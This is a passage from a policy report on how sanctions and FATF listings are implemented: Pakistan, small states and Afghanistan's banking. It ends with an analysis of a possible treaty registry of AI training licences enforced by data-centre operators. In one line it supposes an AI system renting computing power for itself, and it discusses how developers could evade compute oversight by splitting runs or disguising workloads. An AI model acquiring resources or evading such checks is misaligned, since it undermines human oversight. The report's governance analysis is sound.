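The reviews after 2019 examined only the law. The FATF judged results separately, through the action plan and its visit. Its 2021 and 2022 statements give no figures for accounts frozen, money seized or leaders convicted, so an outsider can check that Pakistan changed its laws but has to trust the FATF's judgment that the authorities were using them.

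### How the grey list puts pressure on a country

The grey list carries no formal penalty. The FATF encourages governments to consider its findings when they assess risk, but does not call for stricter checks on customers from grey-listed countries. Foreign regulators then pass the list to their banks, as the Reserve Bank of India did in June 2021. A bank that updates its risk scores may ask more questions about a payment from Karachi, hold it for longer or close a Pakistani bank's account. As with American pressure over Iran, much of the harm comes from foreign banks that want to avoid trouble with their own regulators.

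Some governments go further than the FATF asks. EU law requires banks to apply stricter checks to dealings with countries on the European Commission's high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's. The EU kept Pakistan on its list until March 2023, five months after the FATF removed it.

The institute ISSI (2022), in Islamabad, names a weaker currency and closer scrutiny of international transactions among the effects of grey-listing, but gives no figures. Three studies have tried to measure the cost:

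- Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) compared countries' cross-border payments before and after listing, using data from SWIFT, the network that carries most banks' payment messages. The number of payments a country received fell by up to 10 percent, while the number it sent did not change.
- Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They used machine learning to select the other factors to control for, and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average.
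- Sardar (2021), writing for the Pakistani think tank Tabadlab, put the loss to Pakistan's economy at $38 billion between 2008 and 2019, a period that included earlier spells on the list.

The payments study measures the effect most directly, though it counts messages rather than the amount of money sent. The IMF paper's figure is very large, and it is an average that may not fit Pakistan. Countries often get into trouble with the FATF when their institutions are already failing in other ways that frighten investors, and control variables cannot fully separate the effects of those failures from the effect of FATF action. The Pakistani estimate is the least secure. It attributes a large share of the loss to lower household and government spending, but Pakistan also had floods, power cuts and two balance-of-payments crises in the same years.

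Countries on the grey list can still receive official loans. The IMF approved a loan of about $6 billion to Pakistan in July 2019, thirteen months after the grey-listing, although the Basel AML Index's *Country briefing* describes removal from the list as essential for Pakistan to regain access to foreign assistance and investment.

### Does it reward paperwork?

Critics of the grey list argue that it leads governments to pass laws and write guidelines to satisfy inspectors. Pakistan's record partly supports this. It passed several reforms in the three months before a review deadline, and its legal ratings rose sharply while its published effectiveness rating did not change. An earlier listing had ended in 2015, and three years later the FATF again found serious weaknesses.

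However, the new laws changed what banks had to do. They also made it clear that UN listings applied to jewellers and savings offices, which could reasonably have doubted this before 2019. Pakistan kept up the daily work of implementing listings after the pressure ended. In March 2026, more than three years after leaving the grey list, it still turned two UN listings into orders within a day, faster than the EU. Neither fact shows how much money was frozen.

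A government can also misuse the standards. When the FATF removed Nicaragua from the grey list at the same meeting as Pakistan, it expressed strong concern that Nicaragua might be misapplying the standards to suppress its non-profit sector. Nicaragua had met the technical commitments in its plan, so the FATF had little reason under its own procedure to keep it listed. In 2023, the FATF rewrote its Recommendation on non-profit organisations to stress that measures must be proportionate to risk.

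### Does it fall unfairly on poorer states?

In June 2021 the grey list had 22 jurisdictions, most of them developing countries. It also included Malta, an EU member, and the Cayman Islands, so wealth alone did not keep a financial centre off the list. But a rich country can more easily hire the lawyers, bank supervisors and analysts needed to carry out an action plan, and its banks are less likely to lose foreign accounts while it is listed.

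Syria and Yemen are the worst examples of this problem. Both made commitments to the FATF in 2010, and by June 2014 the FATF had found that they had completed their plans. But it could not send inspectors because of the wars there, so both countries were still on the list in 2021.

Governments also suspect political motives. In September 2019 Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, accused India of trying to push his country onto the FATF's harsher "blacklist" in order to "bankrupt the country", according to The Wire's *FATF Arm Finds Critical Gaps in Pakistan's Actions Against Terror Groups*. India, unlike Pakistan, is a member of the FATF, but the FATF decides by consensus, which makes it hard for one rival to impose a listing alone. The APG's evaluators had also documented defects in Pakistan's law.

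Pakistan has a stronger complaint about prosecution. In July 2025 the FATF reported that 69 percent of the jurisdictions it and its regional bodies had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing. Pakistan spent an extra year on the grey list over a weakness that most of them share. The FATF could reply that few of those jurisdictions have as many leaders of UN-listed groups living on their territory, so the same weakness does more harm in Pakistan.

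In October 2024, the FATF changed its selection rules to give priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial-sector assets. It reviews countries the UN classes as least developed only if it finds they pose a significant risk, and gives them up to two years to improve first. Fewer poor countries should therefore end up on the grey list, but some poor countries matter for the 1267 Committee's work. Uganda, where Nabagala comes from, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the UN places her, are in the least-developed group, and the FATF has grey-listed both in the past.

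### The global record

Pakistan's problems were common. Of the eight countries with open cases in the FATF's statement of June 2018, six still had work to do on asset freezes: Ethiopia, Pakistan, Serbia, Sri Lanka, Trinidad and Tobago, and Tunisia. The other two, Syria and Yemen, had finished their plans on paper. Three years later, at least six of the 22 countries on the list had work on asset freezes in their plans, including Burkina Faso, Haiti and Myanmar.

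Countries have done better at writing laws than at applying them. In 2022 the FATF put satisfactory legal compliance with its Recommendations at 76 percent, up from 36 percent in 2012. In June 2025 it reported that only 16 percent of assessed countries were highly or substantially effective at preventing the financing of weapons of mass destruction, the outcome that covers the UN lists on North Korea and Iran. The first figure averages all the Recommendations and the second covers a single outcome, so they are not directly comparable. But the share of sampled jurisdictions that apply weapons-related listings without delay, 34 percent, is also far below 76 percent.

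A low effectiveness rating does not always mean that listed people are moving money. A small country whose banks have no listed customers may have nothing to freeze, and it then has to persuade the evaluators that its banks would have found a listed person. States with few staff find it hardest to produce that evidence.

### Passing on a listing in small and poor states

Mauritius, an island financial centre with about 1.3 million people, has one of the strictest systems. Under a 2019 law, the freeze applies no later than 24 hours after the UN publishes a change, whether or not the government has issued a notice. The Bank of Mauritius' *Implementation of Targeted Sanctions* requires banks to check their customers and report the result to the central bank within the same 24 hours, even if they find no match.

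The compulsory report lets the central bank see which banks have not checked, which it could not do if banks reported only matches. But it would not have exposed a fault like Starling's, because a bank whose software skipped most of the list would have reported in good faith that it had found no matches. The rule also creates work of little value, because banks must screen and report again after every amendment to the UN list, even one that only records the end of a review.

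Even this system's guidance contains errors. The Bank of Mauritius' document includes the revived Iran sanctions in its main list of UN regimes, but a list of active regimes in the annex omits Iran and includes Mali, whose sanctions the Security Council let lapse in 2023. The annex could mislead a compliance officer who relied on it, though it would not affect a bank that loads the UN's own data file.

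The FATF added Mauritius to its grey list in February 2020 even though the country had the right law. By June 2021, it judged that Mauritius had substantially completed a plan that included better supervision and training for investigators.

Mozambique's central bank does much less. For Nabagala's listing, it posted the note verbale that the UN Security Council (2026) had sent to missions in New York. The note contains her full entry, including the Arabic spelling missing from the circulating copy of Pakistan's order. But it is written in English for diplomats, and Mozambique's official language is Portuguese. It contains no reference to the Mozambican law that imposes the freeze, no deadline and no instructions on where banks should report. A large bank with a foreign parent company probably screens against the UN list anyway, but a small local lender has to work out its duties from the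 note.

Guyana's financial intelligence unit, the office that receives reports of suspicious transactions, takes a similar approach. It posted the UN Security Council's press release on al-Khatouni's listing without adding instructions. English is Guyana's official language, so banks can read the entry easily, and copying the UN's text avoids retyping errors. In both countries the information is accurate, but it does not tell a bank unfamiliar with the law what its obligations are.

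The British Virgin Islands, a small but wealthy territory, gives more guidance than these notices do. Each update in the BVI Financial Services Commission's *United Nations Secretariat Updates* (2026) links to the UN's documents and ends with a short list of "key actions" and an office to contact. When the Committee removed seven men in May 2026, the key actions included unfreezing assets and resuming transactions, which the British and Swiss notices on removals did not mention. The Commission's staff still make mistakes, such as misspelling Nabagala's surname as "Nabagal" in the link to her press release. Mozambique and Guyana could add a similar cover note at little cost, but their smaller banks would still need software and trained staff to act on it.

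## Afghanistan after August 2021: lawful payments that banks refused

Banks can also refuse payments that sanctions do not prohibit. After the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, foreign banks stopped most transfers to Afghanistan, including money for food and clinics. The UN sanctions applied to people and groups linked to the Taliban, and neither the UN nor the United States had banned trade with Afghanistan or aid to it.

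Over-compliance means that a bank refuses more than the law requires. De-risking means withdrawing service from a whole group of customers, such as charities or one country's banks, without assessing each customer separately.

### Listed men in the government

The Security Council has kept separate sanctions lists for the Taliban and Al-Qaida since 2011. In September 2021 several men on the Taliban list became ministers. Sirajuddin Haqqani, leader of the militant Haqqani Network, took over the interior ministry. Another listed man, Noor Ahmad Agha, later ran the central bank.

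The asset freeze also covers indirect payments to a listed person. A charity importing medicine had to pay customs duty to a ministry, and a bank could not easily tell whether this counted as paying the listed man who headed it. The United States had also designated the Taliban as a whole, so a payment to their government might breach US sanctions even if no individually listed person received any of it.

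### The legal repairs

OFAC acted first, issuing two general licences in September 2021. These are standing permissions that anyone may use without applying. One covered humanitarian aid and the other food, medicine and medical devices. A third, issued in December, covered money that Afghans abroad send to their families.

The Security Council adopted resolution 2615 on 22 December 2021, more than four months after the Taliban takeover. Under the resolution, humanitarian aid and "other activities that support basic human needs" do not violate the asset freeze on those on the Taliban list. The resolution also permits the processing and payment of the necessary funds, so it protects banks as well as charities. It encourages aid providers to make reasonable efforts to keep listed people from benefiting.

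The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2615 (2021)* (2021) records disagreement over what the exemption covers. The American representative counted education, energy and water among the basic needs it covered, while the French representative stressed that it excluded development work. A bank asked to process a payment for power line repairs could have cited that debate to justify either making or refusing the payment. China had objected to a time limit in the original draft, and the final text requires only a review after one year.

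OFAC issued three more licences the same day, and its broadest, *General License No. 20*, on 25 February 2022. That licence authorises all transactions with Afghanistan or its governing institutions that American counter-terrorism sanctions would otherwise prohibit. It still forbids transfers to the Taliban, the Haqqani Network, companies in which they own half or more, and blocked officials, unless the payment is for taxes, import duties, permits or utility bills.

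Under OFAC's *Afghanistan-Related Sanctions* guidance, a ministry is generally not blocked merely because a blocked person leads it, and that person may sign a contract on its behalf. Banks may clear payments through private and state-owned Afghan banks. Foreign banks do not risk their correspondent accounts in the United States by handling payments that the licences would allow an American to make.

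On 9 December 2022 resolution 2664 created a similar exemption from the asset freezes in all UN sanctions regimes. It covers UN agencies, other international organisations, charities that take part in UN aid plans, and their partners. The Council limited the exemption to two years for the 1267 Committee's list. Charities needed that exemption in places such as north-west Syria, which HTS then controlled. A bank has little reason to build procedures around an exemption that may end within months, but the Council removed the time limit, in resolution 2761, only three days before the exemption would have lapsed.

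### The lag in copying an exemption

An exemption from UN sanctions, like a listing, needs legal force in each country. Governments took far longer to adopt the December 2021 exemption than they usually take to adopt a new listing.

| Jurisdiction | Time to apply a new UN listing | Time to apply resolution 2615 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OFAC decides separately | Same day |
| United Kingdom | None; automatic | About 5 weeks |
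| EU | 6 and 9 days in two cases in 2026 | About 6 weeks |
| Canada | None; automatic | About 18 months |

Resolution 2664 took a similar time to implement. OFAC issued licences within two weeks. Britain and the EU took about two months, and the EU took until the end of March 2023 to cover the sanctions regimes in which it adds its own names to the UN's list.

Where UN listings apply automatically, adding a name requires no new legal text, but officials have to draft text for an exemption because it changes what the freeze forbids. In August 2026 an amendment to the Taliban list took effect in Canada immediately, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Canada implements recent UNSC counter-terror updates* (2026). But the Council's exemption did not alter Canada's separate criminal offence of financing terrorists, so Parliament had to amend the Criminal Code.

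In June 2023 Canada passed a law that exempted life-saving aid but required organisations to apply for permission for other work. A year later the government had issued no permits, according to International Crisis Group's *After the Aid Axe* (2025), a report based on interviews with bankers, diplomats, aid workers and Taliban officials. Britain, Australia and New Zealand allowed humanitarian work and support for basic needs but restricted development aid.

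### Refusals and delays

Banks remained reluctant to send money to Afghanistan after the Council acted. In early 2022 Kate Phillips-Barrasso of InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations, said that few financial firms allowed transfers there. In Devex's *Sanctions and banks make it a struggle to get money into Afghanistan*, she said these firms felt that the work "still reeks of effort and risk" even with explicit permission. In February 2022 the Red Cross was paying some workers' salaries through informal money exchanges, according to The Star's *Paralysed banking system pushing Afghanistan towards collapse*.

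The World Bank's *Afghanistan Private Sector Rapid Survey* (2024) has the best figures. It covered 422 registered firms in five provinces in March 2023, and 76 percent reported trouble making or receiving international payments, almost the same as the 78 percent in a smaller survey nine months earlier. General License 20 was already in force during both surveys. The report gives 404 firms as the base for the 2023 figure but elsewhere counts only 112 that made international payments, so the true base may be much smaller. The survey also tends to miss firms that had closed, perhaps because they could not pay their suppliers.

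Many firms used hawala instead of banks. In this traditional system, a dealer in one city asks a dealer in another to pay the recipient, and the two dealers settle their debts later. Before August 2021, most formal businesses made their domestic payments mainly through banks. By 2023, cash and hawala accounted for more than 90 percent of these payments.

The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Afghanistan should be open for business* (April 2023) reports that one European bank needed 40 to 50 staff for a single transaction. An Afghan bank executive told Crisis Group in 2024 that his bank had tried for years to send $3 million to an American software company for updates, and had finally smuggled currency out of Afghanistan to pay the bill. General License 20 authorises commercial payments, so the attempted transfer was probably lawful.

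By October 2025, Crisis Group found, wire transfers had started to get through and a few European banks had quietly resumed business with Afghanistan, though these links were precarious. By one estimate, Afghans abroad sent home $3.5 billion through formal banking channels in 2024, including capital that businesses moved back. *Länderreport Afghanistan* (2026), by the German migration office BAMF, still described the country in March 2026 as excluded from the international banking system. That description is too strong if the remittance estimate is even roughly right, but it fits the experience of a company that cannot find a bank to pay its supplier.

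Charities had similar trouble before 2021 and in other countries. In a 2017 survey, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported banking difficulties, and 37 percent reported delayed wires, according to Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits*. Merrick (2025), in *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report*, described a study in which 42 percent of Muslim-led charities had lost banking services completely. An aid worker in the Middle East recalled that when banks held up payments, local suppliers came to the charity's offices and demanded their money at gunpoint. Spencer and Alderson (2025) found that de-risking disproportionately affects local organisations, especially women-led and Muslim faith-based ones.

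### Frozen reserves and weak local banks

Some of Afghanistan's payment problems had causes other than sanctions. The central bank, Da Afghanistan Bank, lost access to more than $9 billion in foreign reserves, about $7 billion of it in the United States. The UN had not listed the bank, but no government had recognised the Taliban, so none of their officials held the credentials needed to withdraw the money. In February 2022 a US presidential order separately blocked the reserves held in the United States, and General License 20 did not change that order.

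Without its reserves, the central bank could not hold the usual dollar auctions it used to steady the Afghan currency. Donors also stopped development aid, which had covered about 75 percent of the previous government's budget. The economy shrank by a quarter over 2021 and 2022. Foreign banks could not have replaced the lost income even if they had all applied the exemptions perfectly.

Afghan banks were also short of cash. The central bank limited withdrawals, which gave customers little reason to deposit more money. In the World Bank's survey, 47 percent of firms had difficulty with payments inside Afghanistan. These payments need no foreign bank, so most of the difficulty probably came from the local cash shortage. Refusals by foreign banks help explain why international payments were even harder. The World Bank's *Afghan Economy Expands Amid Persistent Challenges* (2025) found that the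 banks were still fragile in December 2025, with more bad loans and much of the country's cash circulating outside them.

The United States would not return the Afghan central bank's reserves until the Taliban replaced the men they had appointed to run it, some of whom were under sanctions. According to Crisis Group, American officials admitted privately that the closure of girls' schools also influenced the decision to withhold them. Foreign banks had a further reason for caution after 2022, when the APG, the FATF's regional body, made Afghanistan an inactive member. Banks treat transfers linked to the country as high-risk.

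### Why a bank refuses a payment it may lawfully make

A bank earns a small fee on a payment but can face a very large penalty if the money reaches a listed person. Its expected profit is the fee, minus the cost of checking the payment, minus the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. The figures below assume, for illustration, a fee of $500 and a penalty of $20 million.

| Situation | Cost of checks | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Expected result |
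|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | $200 | 1 in 20,000 | $1,000 | −$700 |
| Exemption, same checks | $200 | 1 in 200,000 | $100 | +$200 |
| Exemption, fuller checks | $600 | 1 in 200,000 | $100 | −$200 |
| Ten payments for one vetted charity | $150 each | 1 in 200,000 | $100 | +$250 each |

In the first row, the bank loses money on average although 19,999 payments in 20,000 cause no trouble. The exemption cuts the risk to a tenth of that level, but the bank may also need to read the charity's contracts and trace its local suppliers to establish that the exemption applies. If this raised the cost of checks to $600, the bank would refuse the payment even with no chance of a penalty. The European bank that needed at least 40 people for one transaction faced this problem on a much larger scale.

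The last row assumes that $500 of the cost goes to checks on the charity itself, which are needed only once. Spread over ten payments, that is $50 per payment, plus $100 to check the payment itself. A large aid agency with regular transfers is therefore a more attractive customer than a small Afghan charity that sends money twice a year.

The calculation also leaves out the people waiting for the money. If the bank refuses a lawful payment for a clinic, the clinic suffers nearly all the harm, and regulators are unlikely to fine the bank.

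### The case for caution

Some of the banks' caution was reasonable. The Taliban keep the state budget secret, and in March 2023 the central bank's auditors heavily qualified its accounts for 2022 or earlier. The sanctions lists do not name every member of the Taliban. To identify members, OFAC recommended checking the SDN List, internal records and open sources, which may not reveal who really owns an Afghan trading company. It is also unclear exactly what counts as "basic needs", although about half of all foreign aid in 2024 fell into that category.

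The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction reported in 2024 that organisations with US aid funding had paid almost $11 million in taxes and fees to the Taliban-run government since August 2021. The licences allow such payments, but a senior Republican congressman called the finding "unacceptable". In August 2025 the Inspector General reported that the Taliban used force, among other means, to direct aid where they wanted it. A bank that expects political attitudes to change may avoid even payments that current rules clearly allow.

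These are good reasons to look closely at a payment to a ministry or an unknown company, but much weaker reasons to refuse a UN agency, a known medical supplier or every regional bank that does business with Afghanistan. Refusal also may not stop the money, and money sent through hawala or smuggled as cash leaves fewer records for the authorities than a bank transfer.

### What the remedies achieved

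The exemptions protected banks legally but did not quickly restore service. In December 2024, three years after resolution 2615, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2763 (2024)* still encouraged states and aid providers to make "full use" of the earlier resolution. Crisis Group wants the EU and others to copy the wider American licence, so that banks need not decide whether a repaired road counts as a basic need. This would reduce the cost of checks as well as the risk of a penalty. The firms surveyed in 2022 and 2023 still had trouble even though the American licence was in force, so a wider exemption alone would probably not be enough.

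Another option is a comfort letter, in which an authority assures a bank that it will not penalise the bank for a payment described in the letter. Such a letter cannot bind another country's regulator, and it does not cover the cost of the bank's checks. OFAC's published answers give much the same assurance to all banks at once, and banks can use its licences without individual assurance. The answers and licences helped to clarify the law, but nobody has measured how many payments went through because of them.

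The UN's cash flights had the clearest effect. From December 2021 the UN flew banknotes to Kabul to pay for aid work, bypassing the foreign banks that refused transfers. The cash helped steady the Afghan currency and gave private importers dollars to buy wheat and fuel. But the flights did not restore ordinary banking, and they depend on aid funding. According to the Norwegian Refugee Council, humanitarian funding fell from $3.3 billion in 2022 to $1 billion in 2025, and donors had provided only $450 million by August 2026. As the cash shipments shrink, importers depend more on the few European banks that have returned.

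In September 2022 the United States also decided to move $3.5 billion of the frozen reserves to a trust fund in Switzerland, partly to support the Afghan financial system. The Taliban refused to recognise the fund, and three years later they had still not agreed with its backers on how to use it to revive the central bank.

Removing ministers from the list would deal with the original problem, but the UN's conditions for removal require members of the Taliban to make peace with a government that no longer exists. Apart from resolution 2615, the Council has not substantively updated the sanctions regime since the takeover, according to Security Council Report's *Afghanistan* (2026). In February 2026 Pakistan asked for a deadline for reviewing the sanctions, but the Council left it out of resolution 2816, which kept the asset freeze in place.

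## A treaty registry of AI licences checked by data-centre operators

Some researchers want the companies that run large data centres to take on duties like those of banks. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and many developers rent them. Under a treaty, a company that rents out chips might have to check an international registry of licences before letting a customer start a large training run, and stop the run if a regulator withdrew the licence. No such treaty or registry exists, but parts of the idea appear in researchers' proposals, in AI laws that set thresholds for computing power, and in an American rule on chips that took effect on 19 November 2026.

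### Proposals since 2023

Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, a duty called "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government place a similar duty on companies that rent out computing power. They acknowledged taking the idea from banking, as Microsoft had before them. At the time, American cloud companies could rent out their most powerful chips without checking who the customer was.

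The duty would begin once the rented chips had performed more than a set total of arithmetic operations. Operators can work out this total from their bills, because they charge by the chip-hour. They would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who fit risk profiles set by the government. An operator can also cut a customer off at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip once a company has exported it. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers partly for that reason, and partly because they expected a ban to push China towards its own chips or other suppliers. They also wanted operators to confirm that each customer was a real legal entity, in case an AI system tried to rent computing power for itself.

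*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and others, gives operators four roles: securing their sites, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. To do the verifying, an operator confirms the customer's identity, classifies the work (as training a new model or running a finished one, for example) and adds up the computing power used.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether a country's AI regulation meets an international standard. It would certify countries rather than companies or projects. GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, names the UN's aviation and shipping agencies as models, and the full report adds the FATF.

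*International Governance of Civilian AI* suggests that states enforce the standards by banning imports from uncertified countries if AI played a part in the goods' supply chain. Such a ban would hurt a country far more than being on the FATF's grey list. It would also be harder to apply now than in 2023, because companies use AI to design, program and market so many products that a customs officer could hardly tell which ones the ban covered.

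Later work deals with governments that do not trust each other. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have states track AI chips and verify their use. Earlier that year, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six ways to verify an AI agreement, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They noted that some of the technology did not exist yet.

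Egan and Heim compare operators with banks, and Trager and colleagues model certification partly on the FATF, but neither work compares an AI registry with the UN's sanctions lists. The comparison here assumes a registry in which treaty members agree on a threshold for training runs. A national regulator would examine a developer's plans and issue a licence, and a treaty secretariat would publish the licence's number, holder, maximum number of operations and expiry date. Operators would have to look up the licence before supplying computing power above the threshold, and stop the run if the regulator revoked the licence.

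Governments have not agreed on anything close to such a registry. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His appeal does not bind any government.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

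American export controls long restricted where companies could ship advanced chips, but largely did not restrict remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that they did not cover supplying computing power over a network (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country.

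ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, gained the use of more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway in this way, according to Morales (2026) in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The customer on paper was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a subsidiary in Singapore. The operator, the British company Nscale, did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for a US share listing.

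BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for such arrangements. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs one if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to a significant volume of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

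A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. ByteDance's chips in Norway would exceed the threshold six times over.

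Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share work over a network. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, but it would have trouble training one large model across them.

The rule places several duties on exporters and operators:

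- They must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.
- An operator needs a licence if it starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips have arrived, even if it had no part in the original export.
- An operator that already served such customers has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions".

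BIS decides on each application case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. ByteDance could therefore rank videos on these chips without a licence but would need one to train a chatbot on them, and the data-centre operator would have to know which ByteDance was doing.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because they might be diverted to China. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they buy.

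BIS (2026) announced that the US Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS can threaten to cut off an operator's supply of new chips, much as the Treasury, through OFAC, can threaten to cut off a foreign bank's dollar accounts. A bank needs its dollar accounts every day, but an operator that loses access to new chips can keep using its existing ones for years.

BIS had already asked for customer checks in narrower cases. A 2024 programme offered overseas data-centre operators advance approval to receive chips after a review that could cover their customers and security, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host country also had to give assurances. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* opened the way for sales of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China. Baker McKenzie notes that applicants must certify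 that they have know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards. According to PolicyRisk, they must also list intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Operators have some reason to complain about the changes. In May 2026, guidance from BIS (2026) told bona fide operators that they did not have to stop activities that complied with its regulations. The new rule followed six months later, and Morrison Foerster thinks its claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers are open to dispute. A company that relied on the old opinions may now have to defend its past deals as well as apply for a licence.

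### The chain, link by link

The table compares the UN sanctions chain, the American rule and a registry of the kind assumed above. The last column is conjecture.

| Link | UN sanctions listing | US chip rule | Possible AI licence registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding body | 1267 Committee | BIS, with a text from the Treasury and National Security Council | National regulators; a treaty secretariat publishes their decisions |
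| Binding authority | Chapter VII of the UN Charter, over all member states | US export law, applied abroad to chips based on US technology | The treaty, over states that join it |
| National act | Automatic effect, or a new order for each name | Section 744.24 of the US export regulations | A licensing law in each member state |
| Regulator | OFSI, the FCA and their counterparts | BIS | An AI regulator, subject to peer assessment |
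| Private operator | Banks | Chip exporters and data-centre operators | Data-centre operators |
| Check | Name, birth date, documents, ownership | Customer's headquarters and parent company; capacity supplied | Licence number, holder's identity, operations used |
| Penalty | Fines or prosecution | Fines, prosecution or loss of future chips | Fines or closure; trade penalties for states |
| Appeal | Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list; some courts review national copies | Within the Commerce Department, with little review by courts | Courts of the state that issued the licence; perhaps an international reviewer |

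A registry's main weakness would be its authority to bind states. The Security Council could in theory declare certain training runs a threat to peace and order every state to control them, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision. A treaty would bind only the states that consented to it. States disagree about whether the UN sanctions on Iran are in force, even though those sanctions rest on Chapter VII, and a state that disliked a licensing decision could leave a treaty more easily than it could leave the UN.

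### Where a licence is easier to check than a name

A licence number removes the spelling problem behind Bank of Scotland's failure. The regulator can attach a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the regulator can produce. The operator's software then accepts or rejects the licence without judging how closely "Nabaggaka" resembles "Nabagala". Staff still have to confirm that the customer is the licence holder, but only for a handful of large contracts instead of millions of accounts.

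Missing entries would also be easier to notice in the registry than in a sanctions list. A sanctions list names the people a bank must refuse, so missing entries can go unnoticed, as they did at Starling Bank. Operators would serve only developers in the registry, so if an operator's software dropped most of the entries, it would turn away licensed developers with contracts worth millions of dollars, and they would complain within hours. A revocation could still go unnoticed, because an operator with an old copy of the registry would see a licence that looked valid.

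Large training runs are expensive enough to be hard to overlook. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity, would take about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs nearly $140 million. A data-centre operator can afford to spend $100,000 investigating a customer who wants to do a run of this size, far more than a bank can spend checking a single transfer.

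### Where computing is harder to control than money

A bank can read in a payment message who is paying whom, but a data-centre operator usually cannot see what a customer is calculating. It can measure how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between them. Large training runs tend to keep thousands of chips busy and in constant contact, which helps to distinguish them from the work of answering users' questions. A customer could try to deceive the operator by imitating another pattern, though this would slow the work somewhat. The American exemption for recommender systems makes classification harder, because training a recommender also uses many chips and large amounts of data.

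A developer can also divide its purchases among several operators. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a developer could buy 3 × 10²⁵ from each of four operators, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, and no operator would see a run above the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore want operators to work with each other and with the government to prevent evasion. A registry could add up the use reported under each licence number, but a developer without a licence would use four company names. The operators would then have to find the common owner, as banks do with companies controlled by people on sanctions lists.

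Resale makes it harder for an operator to see who is using its chips. It may rent a thousand chips to one company, which rents them to another. Correspondent banks have the same difficulty seeing the customers of the banks they serve. The American rule covers "indirect" access, so an operator must look beyond its first customer, but each extra company in the chain adds another set of documents it has to rely on.

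Many developers do not rent their chips. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis for its own use. Such a company would have to check its own licence and report itself, much as a bank run by a listed person would have to screen that person. Egan and Heim suggest that companies using their own chips above the threshold could keep similar records. But a government inspector or a monitoring device would have to provide the independent check that an outside operator provides for rented chips.

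Rival states hold many chips, too. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. They note that China records 75 times more server imports of Taiwanese origin than Taiwan reports sending there directly, which suggests that most travel through other countries. Servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia have average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI chips. The estimate is uncertain because the trade figures also include ordinary servers and the total rests partly on one firm's private data. Even a tenth of that total would be enough for a large training run that no American rule on data centres could stop.

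Nanos and colleagues note that the American rule also allows a Chinese company to build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. A treaty that included China could cover such sites as well as Chinese clusters, but only if China let others verify what its operators reported.

### A revoked licence and a nine-day delay

Suppose a regulator revokes a developer's licence and the operator learns of it nine days later, the time the EU took to copy Hamidah Nabagala's UN listing. The developer is using 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. It achieves 40 percent of that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nine days contain 777,600 seconds, so the chips perform:

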